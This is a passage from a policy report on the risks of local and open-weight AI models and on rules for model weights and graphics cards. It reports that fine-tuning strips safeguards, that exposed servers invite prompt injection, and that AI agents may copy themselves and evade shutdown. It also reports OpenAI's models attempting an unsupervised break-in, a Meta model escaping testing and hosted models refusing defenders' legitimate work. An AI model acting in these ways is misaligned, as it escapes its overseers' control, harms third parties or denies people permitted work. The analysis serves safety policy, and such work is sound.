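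Malware could also use a local model. Sokhansanj cites research on malware that uses a language model to keep changing its own code to avoid detection. If such a program depended on a hosted model, the company hosting it could disable many copies at once by closing one account. A model on the infected machine would remove that weakness. But the program would have to find a suitable model there or download one, and even a model with 20 billion weights takes up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A sudden download of that size, on a machine that then slows down, is fairly easy to notice.

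Home computers can also be targets. Ollama, a program many people use to run models, accepts requests only from the same machine unless its owner changes a setting. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that answered requests from the open internet. Using one method, the researchers classified 56 per cent as being on fixed telephone and broadband networks, which include home connections. Using another, they classified 32 per cent as being on telecom and residential networks and another 32 per cent as being in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. They could not identify the type of network for nearly a fifth of the machines.

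When strangers can reach a model running on a personal computer, they can use it for free while the owner pays for the electricity. Requests sent through a home connection also appear to come from an ordinary household, which helps attackers get past filters. The risk is greater on the 48 per cent of machines where the model can use tools, such as running programs or reading files, because an outsider may be able to trick it into revealing private data. At least 201 machines ran the model with standard instructions to ignore its safeguards.

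The survey counted machines that were open to abuse but did not record how many of them criminals had used. More than a third of the machines appeared only once in the scans, and about 5,000 were both capable and nearly always available. Scans also cannot detect the much more private use of models that accept no outside connections. For the exposed machines, the simplest remedies are safe default settings and warnings from internet providers, neither of which requires limiting what people may run.

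Defenders generally have several later chances to stop an attack, such as fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, requiring a second proof of identity at login and watching for unusual traffic. Open-weight models can help with this work. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used them to help repel an attempted break-in by OpenAI's own models in July 2026. A rule that took capable models away from private users would also deprive small organisations that need them for defence.

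### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest case, since one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI tested it against this standard. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They first trained it until it refused almost no harmful requests. They then trained it on biology tasks and taught it to search the web for answers. They compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High level.

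On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even strong fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

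Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, far beyond a home user. But one well-funded group could do the training and publish the resulting model for others to download. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 60 gigabytes, so a gaming computer with plenty of ordinary memory could run it slowly.

The researchers also found that gpt-oss added little marginal risk, since another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. But they had not given the rival models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst. Another weakness of the method is that if every developer compares a new model only with the last one from another developer, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but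 regulators also need a fixed limit to measure the whole series against.

A trial with people is a better test of whether a model helps them cause harm than a test with written answers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, or Kimi K3. The company found that neither model gave them material help towards a biological weapon. A small trial can easily miss a modest effect, but the result is still reassuring about home computers because both models are much larger than any that fits on a gaming graphics card.

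The best hosted models are more worrying. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models respond to dangerous biology questions, gathers the companies' own ratings. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as High. Anthropic has evidence that Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with a basic technical background pursue known biological weapons, but no evidence that it would help experts develop new ones. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro reached the warning level before the company's critical threshold.

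It would be unwise to assume that home models will stay below the dangerous level for years. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in the summer of 2025, and the home model Qwen3.8-27B has since tied with a newer hosted model on one general index. However, OpenAI's rating may have been cautious, and general scores are a poor guide to skill in biology, where a small model may lack specialised knowledge.

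An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers can check who orders dangerous material, laboratories can control access, and the police can investigate suspicious purchases. These measures work wherever the advice came from, including a textbook. They are the best available way to stop an attack, but the possible damage is so great that models still need to be tested before release.

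### AI agents that keep running or copy themselves

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. One fear is that an agent could copy itself to other people's computers and keep running after its operator tried to stop it. Private machines might suit this because no single company could switch them all off. The evidence for this risk is mainly laboratory tests and forecasts. Developers have begun to test for it, and Reflection AI, for example, checked Beam for loss of control alongside its tests on weapons and hacking.

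Model size limits what home computers can send and run. A 27-billion-weight model takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could send it in an hour and a half. Kimi K3 would take about six and a half days to send, and a gaming computer could not run it. Home computers could therefore host many small agents, but not the models that people fear most.

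An agent might not need to copy its weights if it could use a model already running on someone else's machine. The SentinelLABS survey shows that this is possible in principle, but most of the machines it found ran older, fairly small models, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. A rented server would be faster and more reliable if the agent could pay for it.

An agent running on any machine would have to communicate, log in to services and perhaps spend money. Network operators, websites and payment companies could block these activities, and security firms could remove the agent much as they remove other malware. This would be slow if the agent had spread to thousands of home computers whose owners were hard to identify. SentinelLABS considers it impossible to switch off the exposed machines it studied centrally. It is more promising to act earlier, through the developer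 who trains an agent and can test whether it tries to escape.

### Risks that start in data centres

The most serious forecasts concern models that no household can run. An AI system that could take control from humans would most likely appear first at a company that trains leading models, and the company's own staff would be its first users. The attack on Hugging Face is a less serious example, in which OpenAI's models tried to break into another organisation's systems without a human directing each step, and no rule about graphics cards would have prevented it.

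Work that needs huge volumes of text or many agents acting together also runs in data centres, unless someone takes over a great many home machines. The existing approach already puts duties on companies and data centres, which is where these risks arise.

Many of the leading models' abilities may still reach gaming cards within a year or two. How much this matters depends on what people do before then.

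### Whether the delay gives enough time to prepare

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues for waiting. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and expects this lead to last. If companies can keep their own models under control, they will have those six months to warn the public and prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. Even after that, defenders will have better models than attackers.

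Alexander also argues that, for deliberate misuse, governments resist precautions before a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a first small shock. So early rules are worth fighting for only where waiting for that shock would be too late. This is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminal hacking, because a few attacks that cost billions would lead to a ban long before the internet collapsed.

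Alexander expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course. Most attackers are incompetent, and the median death toll of attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks an attack that killed two people instead of one would alarm governments.

Alexander also gives the main objection, which is that attacks of this kind are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that a large attack might become possible before any small one occurs. In a simple model where attempts occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). With a warning period of six months, the chance of no warning is 61 per cent at one attempt a year and 5 per cent at six. Alexander thinks that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly,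 and that hacking will alarm the public in any case. Both claims are plausible, but nobody knows the actual rate of attempts or the length of the warning period.

Local use also makes early attacks harder to recognise as warnings. Without a company's log, investigators may not learn that AI played any part unless they seize the computer and its owner kept a record, so several early attacks could pass for ordinary crimes.

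Some attacks also favour the attacker even after everyone has been warned, because a defender has to protect every system or person while an attacker needs only one gap. Companies can take months to repair a known flaw, and some home devices never receive a repair at all. Developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population can take far longer than six months. A late ban can stop the next release but cannot remove the copies of the model that caused the alarm. Özcan and colleagues therefore argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a costly mistake.

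For home computers, the delay is probably longer than Alexander's six months. But an attacker who can rent chips need not wait for home hardware to catch up. The argument for waiting is fairly strong for fraud and most hacking, where damage builds up visibly and people can repair much of it. It is weak for biological weapons, because the first serious attack could be a disaster. It barely applies to sexual images of children, because that harm is already happening.

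### Where to stop each harm

The table separates recorded harms from those tested or predicted. The last column gives the most useful place to act, which is rarely the home computer.

| Harm | Is home hardware enough? | Evidence | Best place to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Yes | Recorded: 8,029 AI images and videos found in 2025; convictions involving both local and hosted tools | Release of image and video models; sites that share images or adapted models; police work against distributors |
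| Sexual fakes of adults | Yes | Recorded: mass circulation in South Korea; court cases, often with hosted tools | Hosted image tools; messaging services and websites |
| Fraud and voice cloning | Yes | Recorded mainly for hosted models; laboratory results for local ones | Email and telephone networks; banks |
| Cyberattacks | For simpler attacks; the strongest open-weight models need data-centre chips | Government tests; 175,108 exposed machines, with no count of actual abuse | Repair of flaws, secure logins and safe default settings |
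| Biological weapons | Unclear, and likely to change | Laboratory tests and one small human trial; no material help to novices from two large open-weight models | Tests before release; suppliers of materials and laboratory services |
| Agents that spread to private machines | For small models only | Mostly forecasts and laboratory tests | Developers' tests before release; network, account and payment providers |
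| Loss of control over leading models | No | One recorded attempt to break into another organisation; otherwise forecasts | Companies that train the models, and their data centres |

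## Rules on releasing and distributing model weights

Before a developer publishes a model, its weights sit on the servers of one company, which regulators can find and penalize. For some time after publication, most people download the weights from a few websites, and anyone who wants to run the largest models usually has to rent the chips. These are the last points at which a rule can bind a small number of known companies, because once copies are on private disks, regulators have to deal with everyone who kept one.

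### What developers must do before they publish

American policy initially left open weights unrestricted. In 2023 the White House asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for advice on models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA assessed the marginal risk of these models and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, test models and be ready to act. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some very large models, but only closed ones, as Just Security notes. The Commerce Department began to withdraw that rule in May.

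The European Union's AI Act imposes more duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. They lose this exemption if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and must then test and report like any other developer of a model above the threshold.

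The EU AI Act has much less effect after a model is released. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a risky model, but if the weights are public, this can only stop further downloads. Most people who alter a model also avoid a developer's duties, which under the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home on ten million tokens uses less than a millionth of that computation, because developers train such models on tens of trillions of tokens.

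California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, which covers publishing the weights. A developer who has disclosed the risks may still publish the model.

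New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027.

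The federal government has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which an executive order called for in June 2026. The government has not published the framework's text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, describes a 30-day review during which the developer limits its own employees' access to the model and logs who uses it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models and explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them once released. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

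The White House framework's exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies in August that they were considering adding these models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* (2026) cited reports that the White House was preparing to add them. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders cannot check what it now covers.

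Exempting open-weight models from review is hard to defend on safety grounds. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test because of a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and under the reported framework that decision alone would take the new model out of review. The exemption would therefore favor publishing the weights, even though Meta could not withdraw them if the model misbehaved, as it could with a closed model.

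Testing an open-weight model is useful if the testers first put it in the state that an attacker would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, training away the refusals and adding biology training before deciding to publish. This answers the common objection that testing is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, so criminals will not run the version that passed. The test remains relevant after users tamper with the model, although a more skilled attacker may get more out of it than the testers did. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to the objection, which is that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. A company hosting a closed model can watch for both and close the account.

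### Why compute thresholds miss the models people run at home

The laws with firm thresholds use training computation to decide which models to cover. This works badly for home models, as the rule of thumb for training computation shows: 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. For a model with 27 billion weights to reach the European threshold, its developer would need

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 62 trillion tokens of text.

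To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would need ten times as many training tokens as for the European threshold of 10²⁵. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A mixture-of-experts model that activates only 3 billion weights per token would need more than 550 trillion to reach even the European threshold. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning, which adds some computation. Even so, models that fit on a gaming graphics card can improve every few months while staying below both thresholds.

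Larger open-weight models can also stay below the European threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion weights but activates 32 billion at a time. The company trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

Some of the best models in the world now fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If California's way of counting gives the same result, SB 53 does not require a release report for those models. Kaplan also wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation, so a regulator cannot rely on public estimates to find models above the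 threshold and has to ask the developer.

Training computation has become a weaker proxy for a model's capability as companies have changed how they train models. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, took 90 to 99 per cent of the total computation, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from text generated by other models. Rules often don't count the computation used to generate that text, even when it is what makes a small model good.

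A fixed threshold covers more large models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The paper also considers a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover roughly 15 new models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would exclude home models even more firmly, because the threshold would rise with each record training run.

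Companies have also begun to discuss limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set such limits for themselves. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but warned of drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, when a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore allow a modest model that later training had made very good at one dangerous task.

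Computation still helps identify which companies can build the strongest models, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But regulators would do better to decide which releases need testing by looking at what the model can do. The AI Act already lets the Commission treat a model below the computation threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. A regulator could start with a cheap general test and require full biology and hacking tests only of models that clearly beat every open-weight model already in circulation. Small developers would then seldom have to pay for the full set. The regulator would still need a fixed ceiling.

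### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Developers test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. If it is, they can withhold the weights or try to make the model safe in a way that lasts once other people have copies. Refusals do not last long, because developers add them late in training and a little fine-tuning removes them. Researchers have tried two approaches that are more durable.

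One option is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others. Their filter searched each document for a list of terms linked to biological threats, then passed documents with several matches to a classifier that determined whether to remove them. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

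The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training text for some of the models and left it unfiltered for the others. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the models trained on filtered text scored little better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

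The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the alternatives withstood.

How long would that protect a model in someone's home? The longest attack took about

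6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A gaming card that sustains 8 × 10¹³ operations a second could carry out this attack in about 43 hours, or in a week for a model with 27 billion weights. Computation is therefore a weak barrier. It is probably harder to collect 300 million tokens of relevant text, the equivalent of more than 2,000 long books, and to know which parts matter. That might stop a novice, but a skilled group could do it, and if the group published the result, anyone else could download a model with the knowledge restored.

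Users can also get around the filter more quickly by putting dangerous information in the prompt or giving the model a search tool to find it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use information it gets in these ways. Such a model may answer biology questions poorly on its own but still interpret papers competently when a user supplies them. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but its own testers then gave the model web search, which may have supplied some of the missing information.

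Later work, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens did less damage to the skills the researchers wanted to keep, and the method worked better on larger models. On medicine, the largest filtered model performed like an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less computation. That model had fewer than 2 billion weights, so the result may not hold for one a thousand times larger, but the trend is encouraging.

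Filters also make mistakes, and a few missed documents can teach a model what the developer meant to leave out. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to contain such leaks by steering what a model learned from documents marked as dangerous into a reserved set of weights, which they deleted after training. In their tests on very small models, an attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore the knowledge as when a standard method had been used to make a finished model forget it.

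The other approach, tamper-resistant training, trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a new copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, and measures how quickly the copy learns. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack makes less progress. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues described such a method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. However, the training may not protect against attacks the developer did not anticipate. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined the method the same year in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat it.

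Neither approach suits every harm. Filtering training data suits biological weapons fairly well, since the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. It suits hacking badly, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Users may also reject a filtered image model. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator released in 2022. Users complained that it drew people badly, many stayed with the previous version, and the company loosened the filter within weeks.

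A law could reasonably require developers to filter a short list of biological subjects out of training data, because filtering is cheap and seems to make models little worse for ordinary users. But it does not make a model permanently safe. For the models tested so far, someone with the right text and skills could undo the protection in a few days on one gaming card.

### Publishing in stages

Developers can release some parts of an AI system and withhold or delay others. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that components such as weights, data and computing power can each be more or less open, so policymakers should weigh the openness of each one separately. For example, a developer could publish its test results and details of its training data, which help outside researchers, but hold back the weights until it has seen how people use the model.

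Some companies already choose to release a model's weights some time after announcing it. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. A rule could require a longer period, perhaps three months, in which a strong new model is available only as a hosted service. The developer could watch for misuse, let independent testers in and cancel the release if they found something serious. Home users would have to wait longer for the weights. Unlike almost every other control on open weights, this one applies while the developer can still decide not to release them.

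### Websites and cloud companies after release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a rule can still bind the companies that distribute them. A site such as Hugging Face can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the entire file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a quantised or fine-tuned copy would not match. To find altered copies, the site would have to compare the weights or check how the model answers set questions, which takes more work and is likely to produce errors.

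Model weights can remain available online after efforts to remove them. Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies kept circulating. In May 2025, Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) reported that users had moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face.

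Removing a model from one site does little when another accepts the same files. But the Civitai case also shows that only a few companies matter for distribution. Users moved to another large, well-known platform because they wanted a site that was free, fast and easy to search, and a law that covered both sites would have left them with worse options. Pressure on payment companies can also help, since a site that profits from such models needs a way to take money.

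Rules on cloud companies can limit access to models that are too big to run at home. Kimi K3, at 1,400 gigabytes, needs at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government can easily forbid a cloud company to offer such a model as a service. It is harder to stop a customer from renting the chips and loading the weights privately, although the cloud company knows who is renting that many chips.

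In 2025 the Trump administration discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Few companies would accept open-ended liability for models they did not train, so the order might have had much the same effect as a ban on hosting. It would not have affected someone running a smaller Chinese model on a gaming card.

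### Banning models by country

The harshest American proposal targeted individuals as well as companies. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model startled the American technology industry, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, worded broadly enough to cover downloading a model's weights. An individual could have faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and a company a fine of $100 million. Congress did not act on it quickly, and in August 2026 MacCarthy described Chinese open models as widely used by American startups and larger companies.

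Such a ban would be very hard to enforce in private homes. An internet provider can see that a household has downloaded 14 gigabytes from Hugging Face, but encryption hides which file it was. The police would have to learn of the download in some other way or search the computer. The ban would also have to define a Chinese model. In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. Its weights are partly Chinese work and partly Brazilian. A model's country of origin is also no indication of whether it is dangerous.

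Kimi K3, whose results came close to those of the best American models at a much lower price, revived the argument. Uren reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were an option. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

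Bessent also mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but it would not make a copy of a Moonshot model on someone's disk illegal, because the list formally restricts what Americans send to a company. A listing might still frighten American businesses away from Moonshot's models, and Axios described it as effectively cutting off American access.

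The technology industry mostly opposed restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked the government in a joint letter to leave open-weight models unrestricted. Some signatories have an obvious interest, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips people use to run these models, but the case for open weights does not depend on their motives.

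A ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, Uren writes. None of the sensitive data left the company.

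Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. According to Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, which a ban on American use would do nothing to prevent. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* gives another of his reasons, that the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

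Amodei and the signatories therefore agree more than the headlines suggested. The remaining dispute is over how to handle an open-weight model that does have dangerous capabilities. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of origin. Testing is a better basis for a rule than nationality because it targets the danger and leaves harmless Chinese models alone.

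Export controls, which restrict what leaves a country, face a similar problem. In June 2026, an American export control order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips, according to Lawfare. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

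Export controls on open weights can only work before publication, because afterwards anyone abroad can download them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control when they publish but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For an American developer, the obvious chokepoint is the decision to publish. However, requiring a licence to publish would also restrict Americans, and as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, it is unsettled whether the Constitution protects weights as speech.

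### Whether a ban is futile once copies exist

The usual objection to banning a published model is that the ban comes too late. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world in minutes. He says an American ban would therefore stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad could still download the model.

MacCarthy replies that people said the same about guns, and that governments ban many things that determined criminals can still get. Most people would look for a banned model on Hugging Face or run it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four. A ban would drive the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users. MacCarthy wants to ban only models that have failed a safety assessment.

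How well the reply works depends mostly on the model's size. The table assumes 4 bits per weight and a home download speed of 100 megabits per second.

| Model | Size of the file | Time to download | Where people can run it | What a ban on platforms would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | One gaming card | Make it harder to find; existing copies keep working and fit on a memory stick |
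| gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | 80 minutes | A gaming computer with plenty of ordinary memory, slowly; workstations; rented chips | Remove the fastest options for most people |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 31 hours | Rented data-centre chips, or a company's own | Stop most use within the country |

MacCarthy is largely right about Kimi K3, because few people can run it without a cloud company, and those who rent chips abroad have to find a provider willing to serve them. Peng's objection is much stronger for a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, because one person with a copy can share it with any number of others, and nobody needs a platform to run it.

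A ban would have some effect even on small models. Most home users install a model by typing its name into a program such as Ollama, which fetches the file from an online library. If the library dropped the model, a casual user would have to find a copy on a file-sharing network and trust that it contained no malware. Platforms also host the quantised versions, fine-tuned variants and instructions that make a model easier to use, and much of the work of producing them would stop or move to smaller sites. Over a year or two, a banned model would fall behind legal ones and lose most of its users.

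Whether a ban reduces harm depends on who causes it. Many people who make sexual fakes of classmates or colleagues probably use whatever is easiest, so even a small obstacle should deter some of them. Members of the forums that the Internet Watch Foundation monitors already swap adapted models on the dark web, so a ban would hardly inconvenience them. Terrorists fall in between, because they have a strong motive to find a copy but most are not very competent. One who cannot find a safe download may well give up or make a mistake that attracts attention.

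A ban has none of these effects if a similar model stays legal. People who lose access to one model with 27 billion weights will switch to another of the same size and barely notice. A ban therefore has to cover every model with the dangerous capability and take effect before several developers have published equivalents. Testing models before release would achieve far more than banning them afterwards, and a ban is mainly useful for enforcing the tests.

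### What Beijing decides

American law cannot easily make a company in Beijing or Hangzhou test its models before publishing them. MacCarthy sees this as the real enforcement problem and suggests using access to the American market as leverage, along with an agreement with China on a few narrow risks such as biological weapons. That leverage is weaker for free weights than for ordinary products, because a developer earns nothing directly from a download. But Chinese companies want foreign customers. Uren cites a Z.ai manager who said the company needed to be open for people to use its models.

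The Chinese government may restrict releases for its own reasons. In July, Uren described early reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and thought it unlikely that the government would long tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is more cautious. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese policy has long insisted on both goals, and Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

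So far the releases have continued, and Alibaba published another model for gaming cards on 4 December. If Beijing stopped them, it would affect home computing more than any American measure now under discussion, because Alibaba supplies several of the strongest models that fit on one card. Home users would keep the copies they had and could turn to American developers such as Google and Thinking Machines, but improvements would probably come more slowly. The two governments could achieve much of the same safety benefit while blocking fewer releases if both required developers to test for a short list of dangerous capabilities and withhold only the models that failed.

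## Rules on selling and owning graphics cards

A graphics card has to pass through a factory, a warehouse and usually a shop, and nobody can copy it for free as they can a file of model weights. Governments already use this to control the chips that go into data centres. Gaming cards use similar technology, but people buy tens of millions of them a year, mostly to play games.

### Why chips look governable

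*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for regulating AI through its hardware. Large-scale AI is easy to detect because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can exclude a customer by refusing to deliver chips. Officials can measure computing power and check the figure. A few companies dominate the key steps in designing and making the chips. One policy the paper explores is an international register of AI chips, meaning high-end chips for data centres.

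Gaming cards also come from few suppliers. Nvidia had 92 per cent of the market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and AMD and Intel shared the rest, so a rule on what manufacturers may build would bind three companies. Rules are harder to enforce once a card has reached a buyer. An RTX 5090 draws at most about 575 watts, less than many electric heaters, and a game can use as much power as a language model, so power use is a poor sign of AI use. Someone refused by a shop can buy a used card from a stranger for cash, and old cards stay useful for years.

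The number of owners is a bigger obstacle. Manufacturers shipped about 47 million desktop graphics cards in the year to June 2026, based on quarterly figures from the market analysts Jon Peddie Research. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) reports 12.0 million cards for the third quarter of 2025, and *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (I-Connect007, 2026) reports 11.5 million for the fourth. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie) reports 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 11.4 million for the first. Many of these cards are too weak to run a capable model, but the total excludes laptops.

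The same analysts forecast 193 million desktop cards in use by 2030. Their December 2025 forecast was 152 million by 2029, so both figures are rough.

Most of this hardware is used for things other than AI. Nvidia's gaming business brought in $16.0 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). That was about 7 per cent of the company's revenue, but it represents a very large number of gamers. Others use the same cards to edit video or design buildings, and a shop cannot tell which customers will also run a language model.

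### Export law already covers the fastest gaming cards

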